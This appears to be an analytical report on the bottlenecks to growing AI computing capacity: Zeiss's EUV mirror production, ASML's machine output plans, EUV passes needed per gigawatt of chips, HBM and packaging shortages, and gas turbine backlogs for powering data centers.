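Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor arm of the German optics company Zeiss, is ASML's only mirror supplier. It can build the complete optical systems at just two sites, Oberkochen and Wetzlar, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026).

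An EUV mirror starts as a block of material that hardly expands when it warms up. Opticians polish the block to roughly the right curve, then repeatedly measure the surface and remove material from the high spots until the remaining errors are a small fraction of a nanometer. They then coat the mirror with dozens of extremely thin layers, usually alternating molybdenum and silicon, and check it again. A defect in the coating or an error in the curve can make the mirror useless.

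An invented example shows why polishing a mirror takes so long. Suppose its surface starts with errors of 100 nanometers that must be reduced to 0.05, and each two-week pass of measuring and polishing removes two thirds of the remaining error. The mirror then needs seven passes (100 ÷ 3⁷ ≈ 0.046), or 14 weeks. With twice as many polishing machines and measuring chambers, Zeiss could make twice as many mirrors a year, but each one would still take 14 weeks. If its engineers learned to remove 80% of the remaining error in each pass, five passes, or ten weeks, would be enough.

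EUV mirrors also take months to make. To measure the largest ones, Zeiss had to build a vacuum chamber that, according to Tom's Hardware, has more than 100,000 parts and weighs over 150 tons. Zeiss can't buy such equipment ready-made, so producing more mirrors may first require building more measuring machines.

EUV mirrors are made in small numbers, which makes mass production difficult. Patel thinks each EUV machine contains about 18 mirrors. If so, making 65 machines a year takes about 1,200 mirrors, and making 110 takes about 2,000. He calls the work of making them "quite artisanal" and guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do it. That guess is too low if he means everyone who works on ASML's optics. Zeiss SMT had sales of €5.06 billion in its 2025 financial year, which would be over €5 million per person, while the whole Zeiss group sells about €250,000 per employee. He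 could still be right about the specialists who finish the mirrors, whom Zeiss would find hardest to hire or train quickly.

Zeiss (2026) says it is adding around 25,000 square meters at Oberkochen for production and related work. It broke ground in May 2022, and staff moved into the first new building, which contains offices, in July 2026. Zeiss says only that the other buildings will open step by step. It is also building a new factory in Wetzlar. There is no published figure for how many more mirrors either project will allow Zeiss to make.

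ASML stated in its 2025 annual report that the production capacity of Zeiss SMT, which makes the mirrors, limits the number of machines it can make, and that it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss stopped producing for long. ASML helps pay for Zeiss SMT's expansion. At the end of 2025, Zeiss SMT owed ASML €1.91 billion in loans, and ASML had paid another €1.19 billion in advance for optics.

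Zeiss denies that it will hold up the AI boom. One of its executives told Bloomberg that the company can expand further if needed, according to *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (van Gerven, 2026). But Zeiss has a reason to reassure customers, and van Gerven notes that it has been a bottleneck twice before, first when chipmakers began to use EUV in high volume and again during the pandemic chip boom.

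Mirrors are the most likely candidate for the slowest part to expand, because they take months to make, few people can make them and Zeiss's building project has taken more than four years. ASML's statement doesn't prove this, since a supplier that limits output today can still expand as fast as the others. ASML is studying a capacity of 110 machines for 2028, so it presumably thinks Zeiss could supply about 110 sets of optics. But Zeiss would have to start most of those mirrors in 2027 or early 2028, so any production hall that opens later can help only with machines for 2029 and beyond.

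### How ASML is raising output

ASML's plans are clearest for its standard EUV machines, which it calls low-NA to distinguish them from a newer type with larger mirrors. ASML (2026) gave the 2026 figures and the planned increases in its July interview, and the 2025 figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Change | Status in October 2026 |
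|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | – | Shipped |
| 2026 | About 65 | +48% | In progress |
| 2027 | About 85 | +30% | Planned, nearly sold out since July |
| 2028 | About 110 | +30% | Under study, and ASML is looking for ways to go higher |

The 2026 figure looks realistic. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter, a pace of 68 a year. It would have to sell about 21 a quarter to reach the 2027 figure and about 28 to reach the 2028 figure.

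These plans exceed what some experts thought possible. In March 2026 Patel expected ASML to make about 80 machines in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, even if the supply chain expanded very aggressively. If ASML ships 110 in 2028, it will pass his limit about two years early. By July, orders had grown enough that ASML was willing to plan for more. Patel's limit therefore probably reflected suppliers' caution as well as their physical capacity.

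ASML gets much of the increase by finishing each machine sooner. The cycle time was about 22 weeks a few quarters before July 2026. Chief financial officer Roger Dassen told reporters that ASML was now trying to cut it to 15 or 16 weeks, mainly by testing less. "We see opportunities to reduce the testing protocol and still maintain quality," he said.

A shorter cycle time raises output because each machine occupies a cabin, a separate section of the cleanroom, while workers assemble and test it. If a machine stays in one cabin throughout,

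machines per year = number of cabins × 52 ÷ cycle time in weeks.

A cabin can produce 2.4 machines a year if each takes 22 weeks, and almost 3.4 if each takes 15.5 weeks. That is 42% more from the same floor space, provided that Zeiss and the other suppliers deliver 42% more parts.

Going from 44 machines to 110 is a 2.5-fold increase. The shorter cycle time would raise output only 1.42-fold, so ASML would also need about 75% more cabins in use (1.42 × 1.76 ≈ 2.5). Some of the space could come from research and development cabins, which TNW reports ASML is turning over to production. ASML also prepared extra capacity to activate later, after a pandemic boom in which it could meet only about half of demand, according to van Gerven (2026), in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*. It began to use that capacity in earnest in 2026.

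Because of that earlier decision, Fouquet could tell analysts in July that ASML could reach 110 machines without any new cleanrooms, according to Benzinga's transcript, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). ASML had already waited through the lead time for those buildings while demand was lower. It started building a second large campus in Eindhoven only on September 8, 2026. If the campus takes as long as a fab, it will open in late 2028 or 2029, so any machines beyond 110 in 2028 would have to come almost entirely from the existing space.

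Under the faster schedule, a fault that ASML no longer catches in the Netherlands may turn up in the customer's fab, where it delays a factory full of other equipment. ASML's customers seem willing to accept this risk. They have to test the rebuilt machine anyway, so some of the old testing was probably redundant. Taking cabins away from research could also delay later models, which would offset some of the capacity that ASML gains now.

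### The order book

ASML bases its expansion partly on forecasts. Dassen said in July that the company was preparing for 110 machines in 2028, even though it did not have orders for all of them, because customers' signals were so strong. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* reports that customers have begun making down payments on their orders, which makes them less likely to cancel. According to *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026), ASML's plans also allow for a new buyer, Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk is building in Texas.

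Demand outgrew the plan within three months. In July Dassen called 85 machines in 2027 a fair balance between what customers were asking for and what ASML's supply chain could deliver. By October ASML expected to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, though it hasn't said by how much. Some customers also wanted to discuss orders for 2029 and even 2030, but those talks are not orders yet. Customers who expect a shortage have a reason to ask for more machines than they need, so the actual shortfall may be smaller than their requests suggest.

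### Faster models and upgrades

ASML can also raise chip output by making each machine faster. The NXE:3600D could process 160 wafers an hour. Its successor, the NXE:3800E, can process 230, and the NXE:3800F, due in early 2027, should process 260. That is 30 more an hour than the 3800E, or about 19,400 more exposures a month at the 90% uptime Patel assumes. These are rated speeds, and fabs process fewer wafers an hour on layers that need a longer exposure. Patel uses about 75 wafers an hour in his calculations.

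Dassen said that ASML's planned shipments for 2027 would include 30% more machines than its 2026 shipments and add about 45% more wafer capacity. The average machine would therefore be about 12% faster (1.45 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.12), partly because ASML expects to stop making the older 3600D around the end of 2026, when it runs out of the special optics that Zeiss made for it.

Upgrades to installed machines take effect even sooner. Many are mostly software and take a machine out of production only briefly, so the fab can make more wafers without waiting for a new machine or building. Demand for upgrades is strong. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades was €2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, €300 million more than it had expected, and rose to €3.29 billion in the third.

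Upgrades could add a lot of capacity because so many machines are already in use. Patel estimated in March that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines. If upgrades made all of them an illustrative 10% faster, the effect would equal 25 to 30 extra machines, or nearly half of ASML's output for 2026. But ASML can sell a given upgrade only once per machine, and older machines may not be able to take the newest upgrades. A faster EUV machine raises a fab's output only if the fab's other machines can keep up.

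### High-NA machines

ASML's newest EUV machines can print finer patterns because their mirrors collect light from a wider range of angles. The numerical aperture (NA) measures that range. It is 0.33 in the standard machines and 0.55 in the high-NA ones. The smallest line a machine can print follows roughly from

line width ≈ k × wavelength ÷ NA,

where k depends on the process. With k at 0.32, the width falls from 13 nanometers to 8. A single high-NA exposure can therefore replace two or three low-NA exposures on the finest layers, which saves both machine time and processing steps.

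High-NA machines need much larger mirrors to collect the extra light. At about 12 tons, the optics that project the pattern onto the wafer are some seven times as heavy as a standard machine's, and they consist of over 40,000 parts. Individual mirrors are about twice the size of current ones and ten times as heavy. Each high-NA machine therefore takes up more of Zeiss's capacity than a standard one, and both need some of the same specialists. Fouquet says ASML isn't sacrificing its high-NA supply to build more standard machines, but that it is putting far more effort into the standard ones for now.

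Chipmakers are only starting to use high-NA machines in production. In July Intel became the first to make a high-volume processor with one, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel uses the machine for certain layers of some Panther Lake processors. This is a good test of whether high-NA works, but it doesn't yet show that Intel needs it, because Intel has also qualified the same layers on standard machines.

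Samsung plans to use high-NA for memory in 2028, and TSMC by 2030 or 2031. Both committed to the machines in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). TSMC's late date probably has to do with cost. On ASML's July call, an analyst cited TSMC's complaint that high-NA is too expensive and suggested that three exposures on a standard machine might be competitive. High-NA also prints only half the usual field at once, which is awkward for the largest AI processors because they fill the whole field. High-NA is therefore unlikely to relieve the shortage of standard machines before 2029.

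### Other ways to print fine patterns

Chipmakers can print fine patterns without EUV by splitting a layer's pattern across several masks and exposing the wafer once for each. They do this with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, mostly in immersion machines, which have a film of water between the lens and the wafer. China makes 7-nanometer chips this way.

The method becomes slower and more error-prone at finer generations. If a fab could replace each of the 20 EUV layers on a 3-nanometer wafer with three DUV exposures, the number of exposures would rise from about 70 to 110. At a day and a half per exposure, the wafer would take 165 days instead of 105, and each additional exposure could be misaligned. Memory makers are instead replacing multiple DUV exposures with single EUV ones to save money. Patel thinks the industry could return to the older method if computing became valuable enough, but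 considers it unlikely.

Chipmakers that replaced EUV with multiple DUV exposures would still depend on ASML, which also makes most immersion DUV machines. ASML expects to ship about 130 of them in 2026, the same as in 2025, and plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. It is studying another 30% increase for 2028. A fab that used three DUV exposures in place of one EUV exposure would need many more of these machines and cleanroom space for them.

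Another method uses etching to turn each printed line into two thinner ones, so that a fab can make fine patterns with fewer exposures or less advanced machines. The trade magazine Bits&Chips reported on October 1, 2026 that the Belgian research center Imec would test such a process from the company Alixlabs on full wafers. The process is still some way from mass production. Even if it works, fabs would still need lithography machines, though each chip would need fewer exposures.

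China has the strongest reason to develop its own machines, since export restrictions bar ASML from selling it EUV machines and the best DUV ones. heise online's *Lithography systems* reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies were gradually making progress with their own lithography systems, though that is little evidence of progress on EUV. Patel thinks China may have some EUV machines by the end of the decade.

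ASML shipped its first EUV machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, 23 years after an important early European workshop on EUV at Zeiss. Chinese engineers should need less time because they know that the approach works. But besides building a working machine, they would have to develop their own mirror makers and other suppliers before they could produce dozens of machines a year. The first machines would almost certainly go to Chinese fabs.

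## How much computing capacity the lithography machines allow

In March 2026 Patel estimated that chipmakers will have about 700 EUV machines by 2030, enough to make chips for about 200 gigawatts of AI capacity a year if every machine were used for AI. His estimate depends most on how fast the machines run, and he assumed a third of the speed that ASML advertises.

### Machines per gigawatt

Patel counts EUV passes, each of which is one exposure of a whole wafer. A gigawatt of Rubin chips requires 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometers, which need 20 passes each, or 1.1 million in total. It also requires 6,000 wafers at 5 nanometers and 170,000 memory wafers, which bring the total to about 2 million passes. Patel doesn't say how the other 0.9 million are split between these two groups, but there are so few 5-nanometer wafers that he must be assuming about five passes per memory wafer.

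If a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, it makes

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year.

A gigawatt of chips then takes a year's work from about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. He starts with the 250 to 300 machines that chipmakers already had, then adds 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and more each year after that, rising to 100 a year by 2030. That gives roughly 700 machines, enough to make 200 gigawatts of chips a year (700 ÷ 3.5).

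Patel expects data centers in the United States to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. At the same ratio, that would take about 70 machines, or a quarter of those in place. This estimate is rough, because many of the chips are older than Rubin and other countries are building data centers too, but it fits his view that EUV machines will become the main limit only in 2028 or 2029.

The three and a half EUV machines needed for a gigawatt of AI capacity cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt as a whole costs about $50 billion. AI companies could pay twice as much for EUV exposures with little effect on their total costs, so in a shortage they would probably outbid the makers of phones and PCs.

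### Why the machines run below their rated speed

At ASML's rated speed of 230 wafers an hour, a machine would make 1.8 million passes a year. A gigawatt would then need only 1.1 machines, and 700 machines would be enough for more than 600 gigawatts a year.

Part of the gap comes from the dose, the light energy that each square centimeter of the wafer must receive. ASML's product page, *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, gives the machine's rated speed for a dose of 30 millijoules. Patel, Koch and Graphein (2023) explain in *ASML Dilemma* that the required dose rises exponentially as the features shrink. A higher dose slows the machine unless the light source becomes stronger.

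Dose probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The dose would have to triple to at least 92 millijoules to slow a machine from 230 wafers an hour to 75 by itself, which seems high for an average layer. ASML also measures the rated speed with a clean collector, the mirror that gathers light from the tin plasma. In a fab the collector gets dirty, and machines lose time waiting for wafers, running tests and being repaired.

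ASML has published the actual output of its machines, though only for older models. Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023) reported in *EUV Industrialization* that the cumulative number of wafers exposed rose from 59 million to 111 million during 2022, while the number of machines shipped rose from 127 to 181. That is about 340,000 passes per machine, well below Patel's 590,000. Some of those machines had only just arrived, and counting only those shipped at least six months earlier gives about 410,000.

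The machines of 2022 were also slower, rated at 112 to 160 wafers an hour. If the average rating was about 135, they made 29% of the passes possible running at rated speed around the clock, or 35% excluding the newest machines. Patel's 590,000 passes are also 29% of what the current model could make at its rated speed around the clock, so his figure is realistic if chipmakers use the new machines about as well as they used the old ones.

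They may do better. In 2022, 51 machines exposed more than half a million wafers each, up from 15 the year before, and the best one averaged over 2,900 wafers a day for a week, or about 120 an hour. A shortage would give fabs a reason to bring the rest closer to that level. Patel's assumption of 90% uptime matters less. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* put average uptime at around 75% in about 2019, or 85% for customers who put off updates. Using 85% would lower his result by only 6%.

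Patel also left out future gains in machine speed to keep the calculation simple. ASML (2026) has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source and expects it to raise a machine's output to 330 wafers an hour in 2031, 43% more than today. Machine counts are already misleading because newer models are faster. According to AllMind AI's *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), ASML expected its advanced customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 with about the same number of machines. Chips with finer features will use up some of these gains because they need a higher dose of light.

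### Changing the other assumptions

Patel's count of machines looks slightly low. ASML had shipped 181 by the end of 2022 and shipped about 44 a year in 2024 and 2025. If it shipped about 50 in 2023, the total at the end of 2025 was roughly 320. If ASML meets its plans for 2026 to 2028 and then stays at the 2028 level of 110 a year, the total would reach about 800 by the end of 2030. Fewer would be making chips that year, because crews would still be installing the newest machines and chipmakers may have retired some of the oldest.

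Memory could need more passes than Patel assumes. ASML told analysts in July 2026 that new memory generations use more EUV layers, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). If memory wafers came to need eight passes instead of five, a gigawatt would take 2.5 million passes. Memory makers hope to get far more memory from each pass by stacking cells vertically, but Patel doesn't expect this until the end of the decade or early in the next.

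The number of passes per processor wafer can also change. TSMC's second version of its 3-nanometer process used far fewer EUV layers than the first, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Splitting one very fine layer into two exposures adds a pass, but each exposure is faster because it needs a much lower dose, so machine time rises proportionally less than the number of passes.

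AI's share of the EUV machines matters as much as any of these other factors. They also make chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers, and Patel himself says AI won't get all of the machines.

| Change to Patel's assumptions | Machines per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (700 machines, all for AI) | 3.4 | 205 |
| Rated speed of 230 wafers an hour | 1.1 | 635 |
| 340,000 passes per machine, as in 2022 | 5.9 | 120 |
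| Machines 30% faster than he assumes | 2.6 | 270 |
| Eight passes per memory wafer | 4.2 | 165 |
| 800 machines | 3.4 | 235 |
| Half of the machines for AI | 3.4 | 105 |
| The last four changes together | 3.3 | 120 |

The last row's 120 gigawatts is a better guide to 2030 than Patel's 200, because it allows for faster machines and for other customers. It is still a guess, and AI's share is the least certain part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of Patel's 200 gigawatts but more than 40% of the 120.

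Even 120 gigawatts a year is six times what Patel expects the United States to add in 2026. To reach that level in four years, yearly additions would have to grow by 57% a year. If they instead nearly doubled each year, as AI's power use has recently, they would pass 120 gigawatts in 2029, or sooner if the starting figure included the rest of the world.

### Why a ceiling in gigawatts is not a ceiling in computation

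EUV machines limit how many wafers a fab can print, and the power the chips draw determines how many gigawatts those wafers amount to. If designers ran the same chips at twice the power, the limit in gigawatts would double, but the chips would do much less than twice the computing. Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt applies only to Rubin.

If the computing from each gigawatt kept rising by a third every year, as OpenAI's has, 120 gigawatts of chips made in 2030 would do as much computing as about 375 gigawatts made in 2026. The ceiling applies only to what fabs can add in a year, and chips work for several years, so the total in use can be several times larger.

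Some of the improvement doesn't require finer printing. Nvidia made its Hopper and Blackwell chips on the same process generation, yet Patel says Blackwell runs two large Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5, about 20 times faster when each user gets 100 tokens a second. Blackwell's raw arithmetic speed is only two to three times higher, and most of the remaining gain comes from better connections between chips. The 20-fold gain applies to one demanding use of the chips, so the average gain is probably smaller.

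Slow connections between chips also make old fabs a poor substitute for new ones. A modern 7-nanometer design, made without EUV, would outperform the chips of 2020. But each chip would have less computing capacity than one from a new fab, so a model would have to be spread across more of them. By Patel's figures, data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighboring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks.

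### Memory, packaging and logic

Other inputs limit AI chip production until EUV machines become the main constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its leading-edge logic wafers (those at 3 to 5 nanometers). Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a quarterly version of the estimate with slightly lower shares of about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic. That version makes different assumptions about inventories and about how long before a sale each part enters production.

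Companies don't publish these shares, so Epoch AI estimates both demand and supply. For demand, it works out how many chips each designer sold, adds those in inventory and those that export controls blocked from sale, and multiplies by the silicon, packaging and memory in each model. It also allows for parts that manufacturers scrap. For the supply of logic wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process generation by an estimated price, about $20,000 for a 3-nanometer wafer, and scales the result up because TSMC makes only about 90% of the world's total. It takes CoWoS capacity from industry reports and measures HBM supply in dollars, using a 2025 market of $35 billion.

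These estimates are good enough for the comparison. Epoch AI's counts of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers are 4 to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, a small difference compared with the gap between 12% and 90%.

AI chip designers buy 90% of HBM, so they can't get much more by outbidding other industries and have to wait for new production. That share alone doesn't prove a shortage, since hardly anyone else buys HBM. The designers could outbid phone makers for logic production, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a "softer constraint" for 2024 and 2025, although TSMC's lines were busy.

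The quarterly figures show that the packaging shortage eased while memory supply tightened. The four designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 but 84% in the fourth, after TSMC had expanded it from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 in a year. Over the same year, their share of HBM rose from 64% to 97%. The 97% figure is sensitive to Epoch AI's assumptions about Nvidia's inventory, but SK Hynix and Micron were sold out, which also suggests that memory was scarce.

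The four designers' use of HBM rose for two reasons. American export restrictions cut off Chinese buyers at the end of 2024, which left more for the four. They used the extra supply because each chip now has far more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 on the H100. HBM made up 60% of what the four spent on chip components in 2025.

The packaging constraint should keep easing. Industry analysts expect TSMC to reach 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC sizes this capacity to match its expected supply of 3-nanometer wafers, because it would have no chips for extra packaging lines. Chip designers can also use other packaging suppliers. Nvidia has used Amkor for some chips, and Google and Amazon are starting to use a process from Intel.

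### Wafers taken from phones and PCs

When AI used a tenth of leading-edge logic wafers, AI chip designers could double their supply by taking another tenth from other customers. The wafers came from existing fabs, so the extra chips took months instead of years. TSMC had a reason to agree, since AI chips bring in more money and their buyers plan further ahead.

AI has already used up much of this reserve at 3 nanometers, the generation that all the main AI chips are moving to. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They also count AI servers' ordinary processors and networking chips, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%. Raising AI's share from 60% to 86% gives it about 43% more wafers without new fabs. Taking the remaining 14% would then add only another 16%.

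The phones' share is also small when measured in gigawatts. By Chiam and colleagues' count, phone makers planned to use 437,000 of these wafers in 2026. If AI took a quarter of them, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin processors or 1.5 million more of Google's latest chips, enough for about 2 gigawatts by Patel's ratio. All 437,000 would yield enough chips for about 8 gigawatts, but only if there were enough memory and packaging.

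AI chips may later gain another source of wafers. Some phone chips are moving to a 2-nanometer process, which Patel says suits only mobile chips so far. When most AI chips move to it too, their designers can start outbidding phone makers for those wafers. Server processors will be harder to displace. Patel says TSMC would rather make Amazon's ordinary server processors than Amazon's AI chips, because it expects steadier demand for the server processors.

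Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free about 7% of all ordinary memory, equal to nearly 80% of the HBM that buyers want in 2026. But HBM needs three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, so converting all the freed wafers would increase HBM supply by only about 27%. For the next generation of HBM, which needs nearly four times as much, the increase would be about 20%.

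Chiam and colleagues expect a smaller fall of 10 to 15% and think that memory makers have already allowed for it. Patel, who runs the firm that published their analysis, was more pessimistic in the same month. He thought phone sales might drop from 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. Even that would free proportionally less memory, because the cuts would fall mostly on cheap phones, which contain less of it.

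Memory makers also have less reason to switch to HBM than they used to, because the shortage has raised the price of ordinary memory so much that it is now about as profitable as HBM, or more so. AI chip designers will probably have to pay more for HBM in their 2027 contracts to get makers to produce more of it.

They could avoid the problem by putting ordinary memory beside their processors, but the processors would spend most of their time waiting for data. Memory connects along the edge of a chip, where space is limited. One stack of the newest HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second through roughly 13 millimeters of edge, while ordinary memory delivers 0.06 to 0.13 terabytes a second through the same length. The processor could have more memory but would read it only a twentieth to a fortieth as fast. Patel adds that AI companies could already sell much cheaper answers by running their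 models more slowly, but that none do because customers don't want to wait.

### How long the memory shortage will last

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the HBM shortage to last through 2027. The shortage seems more likely to end in 2028 than at the end of 2027, because the new memory fabs will still have to ramp up production after they open.

Demand for HBM could also grow faster than new fabs can add supply. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra to carry about four times as much HBM per processor as its predecessor, Rubin. Nvidia also wants the new memory to run at speeds that manufacturers still struggle to reach at an acceptable yield, and it can't use chips that miss the target.

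Epoch AI cites reports that large customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the EUV machines in them. That would remove much of the financial risk that has made memory makers cautious, but a fab that SK Hynix started now would probably not open until late 2028.

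## Building power plants for data centers

AI computing can't keep growing for long on existing power plants. American developers mostly choose gas for new ones, and the makers of large gas turbines have sold several years of production in advance. Mitsubishi Power's regional head, Javier Cavada, said in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) that the company was signing contracts in mid-2026 for delivery in 2031 to 2034. Smaller generators usually arrive sooner, but most cost more to run.

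### From turbine reservation to first power

A combined-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. The steam turbine raises the share of the gas's energy that becomes electricity from about 40% to about 60%. Two large gas turbines and one steam turbine produce a little over a gigawatt.

The buyer reserves a turbine early because the permit application and the foundations depend on the turbine model. The durations in the table below are rounded, typical figures for the United States, except for the wait for the turbine.

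| Step | Rough duration | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine reservation and wait | About 5 years for a large turbine | At once |
| Air permit | 15 months, including preparation | Once the buyer has chosen a model |
| Gas pipeline | 1–3 years | Alongside the permit |
| Site work and foundations | 12 months | After the permit |
| Delivery and erection | 15 months | When the foundations are ready and the turbine arrives |
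| Commissioning | 6 months | After erection |

This plant would take 48 months to build if a turbine were available at any time and the pipeline were ready. The crews would first need the turbine in month 27, so a wait of up to 27 months would cause no delay. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at about two years in 2021 and almost five in 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). The average wait in 2021 would therefore not have delayed this plant. With a five-year wait, the turbine would arrive in month 60 and the plant would open in month 81, nearly three years later than if the turbine had arrived on time.

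A faster permit would not help that plant. Its developer may even prefer to apply late, because a federal air permit usually lapses if construction doesn't begin within 18 months.

Buyers who reserved before the rush are doing much better. In late 2024, the utility Entergy asked Louisiana's regulators to approve three combined-cycle plants totaling 2.3 gigawatts, mainly to serve a Meta data center. The regulators agreed in August 2025, and Entergy planned to open two plants in late 2028 and the third a year later. It estimated the cost at about $3.2 billion, or $1,400 per kilowatt. By March 2026, according to Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), average prices had risen from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months.

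### Why turbines are hard to make faster

The blades and vanes of the hot section, where burning gas leaves the combustor, limit turbine output. The blades spin, and the fixed vanes between them direct the gas. In the most efficient turbines, the gas reaches about 1,600°C, well above the melting point of the blades' nickel alloy. Air flowing through narrow channels cools the blades from the inside, and a ceramic coating insulates the outside.

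To cast a blade, a foundry makes a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels and molds wax around it. Workers dip the wax in ceramic slurry until it has a hard shell, melt out the wax and pour in the alloy under vacuum. For the most heavily loaded blades, the furnace cools the metal slowly from one end so that its crystals line up along the blade. At 3 millimeters a minute, a blade half a meter long takes nearly three hours to solidify. The foundry then dissolves the core, heat-treats the blade, X-rays it and sends it for machining and coating.

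A flaw at any of these steps can ruin the blade. If there are 15 steps and each spoils 2% of the blades, about 74% survive (0.98¹⁵). If engineers halve the losses at each step, 86% survive, and the foundry delivers 16% more blades without a new furnace. Edgar Lara-Curzio of Oak Ridge National Laboratory has called for such improvements in yield until manufacturers can build more factories.

Few companies can cast turbine blades. Howmet Aerospace, Precision Castparts and Consolidated Precision Products are among the main Western suppliers, and they also cast parts for jet engines. Turbine makers therefore compete for castings with airlines as well as with each other. They can't easily switch foundries, because each new supplier must first prove that its castings meet the required standard.

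Older turbines also need new blades. The Vanguard USA reports from an industry workshop at Oak Ridge that many turbines that went into service around 2000 are now due for major overhauls. Participants also reported shortages of people skilled in precision casting and coating, and raised concerns about the supply of cobalt, yttrium, hafnium and rhenium. Assembly space is therefore one of the easier things for a turbine maker to add.

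A turbine takes less than five years to make. In October 2025 the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility agreed to deliver two 380-megawatt turbines to an American technology company by the end of 2026, about 14 months later. Doosan may already have started on the parts, but the most likely reason for the early date is its short queue of orders. At the larger manufacturers, the rest of a five-year wait is mostly time spent on other customers' orders.

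### The order books

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and their published order figures differ in what they include. GE Vernova combines firm orders with reservations of production slots. Siemens Energy also publishes both orders and reservations, and Mitsubishi's figure covers only its large models.

| Maker | Orders and reservations | Expansion or delivery dates |
|---|---|---|
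| GE Vernova | 122 GW at the end of September 2026 (116 GW in June) | Reported plan: 24 GW a year in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 104 GW at the end of September 2026, of which 65 GW firm | Booked out until fiscal 2028, with 2029 and 2030 filling |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW of large turbines in August 2026 | Large-turbine capacity to double from fiscal 2024 to 2030 |

GE Vernova's figure almost doubled in a year, from 62 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) to 122 in the same quarter of 2026 (Zonebourse, *GE Vernova*, 2026). At 20 gigawatts a year, 122 gigawatts is just over six years of output, up from about three years in 2025 and almost six in June, when the figure was 116 gigawatts.

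The planned expansion would shorten the queue. The reported plan gives no output figures for 2027 and 2029, so the calculation below assumes that output in each of those years is halfway between output in the years before and after. It also assumes that output stays at 30 gigawatts after 2030.

| Period | Output | Total delivered since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2026 | 5 GW | 5 GW |
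| 2027 | 22 GW | 27 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 51 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 78 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 108 GW |
| 2031 | 30 GW | 138 GW |

GE Vernova would finish delivering the 122 gigawatts around June 2031. On the same assumptions, it would have finished the 116 gigawatts it had under contract in June by early February 2031, so three months of new business moved the date by more than four months. Chief executive Scott Strazik expects at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant* (2026). That would move the delivery date to about November 2031.

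Some reservations will probably lapse, but this would shorten the queue only modestly. At Siemens Energy, reservations make up 37.5% of the total. If GE Vernova had the same share and half of its reservations lapsed, its queue would shrink by 23 gigawatts and clear around September 2030, nine months sooner. A new buyer might also get an earlier slot because some customers don't want the first date available.

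Siemens Energy's queue is shorter. Its firm orders stood at about 60 gigawatts at the end of March, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). Penrod's *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026) reported that they reached nearly 70 gigawatts in June after 15 gigawatts of new orders. They fell to 65 gigawatts in September after only 2 gigawatts of new orders. Both changes imply that the company delivers around 6 gigawatts a quarter, or 24 a year. At that rate, the firm orders would take 2.7 years to deliver and the whole 104-gigawatt queue would take 4.3 years, which fits the lead times of three years or more that its executives quoted in August.

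The bank Berenberg attributes the weak last quarter to timing rather than falling demand, according to aktiencheck.de's *Siemens-Energy-Aktie* (2026). The reservations support that view. In June the company expected to end its fiscal year with 90 to 100 gigawatts of combined orders and reservations, and it ended with more. Falling demand remains possible, and it would show in 2027, when customers have to turn 39 gigawatts of reservations into firm orders.

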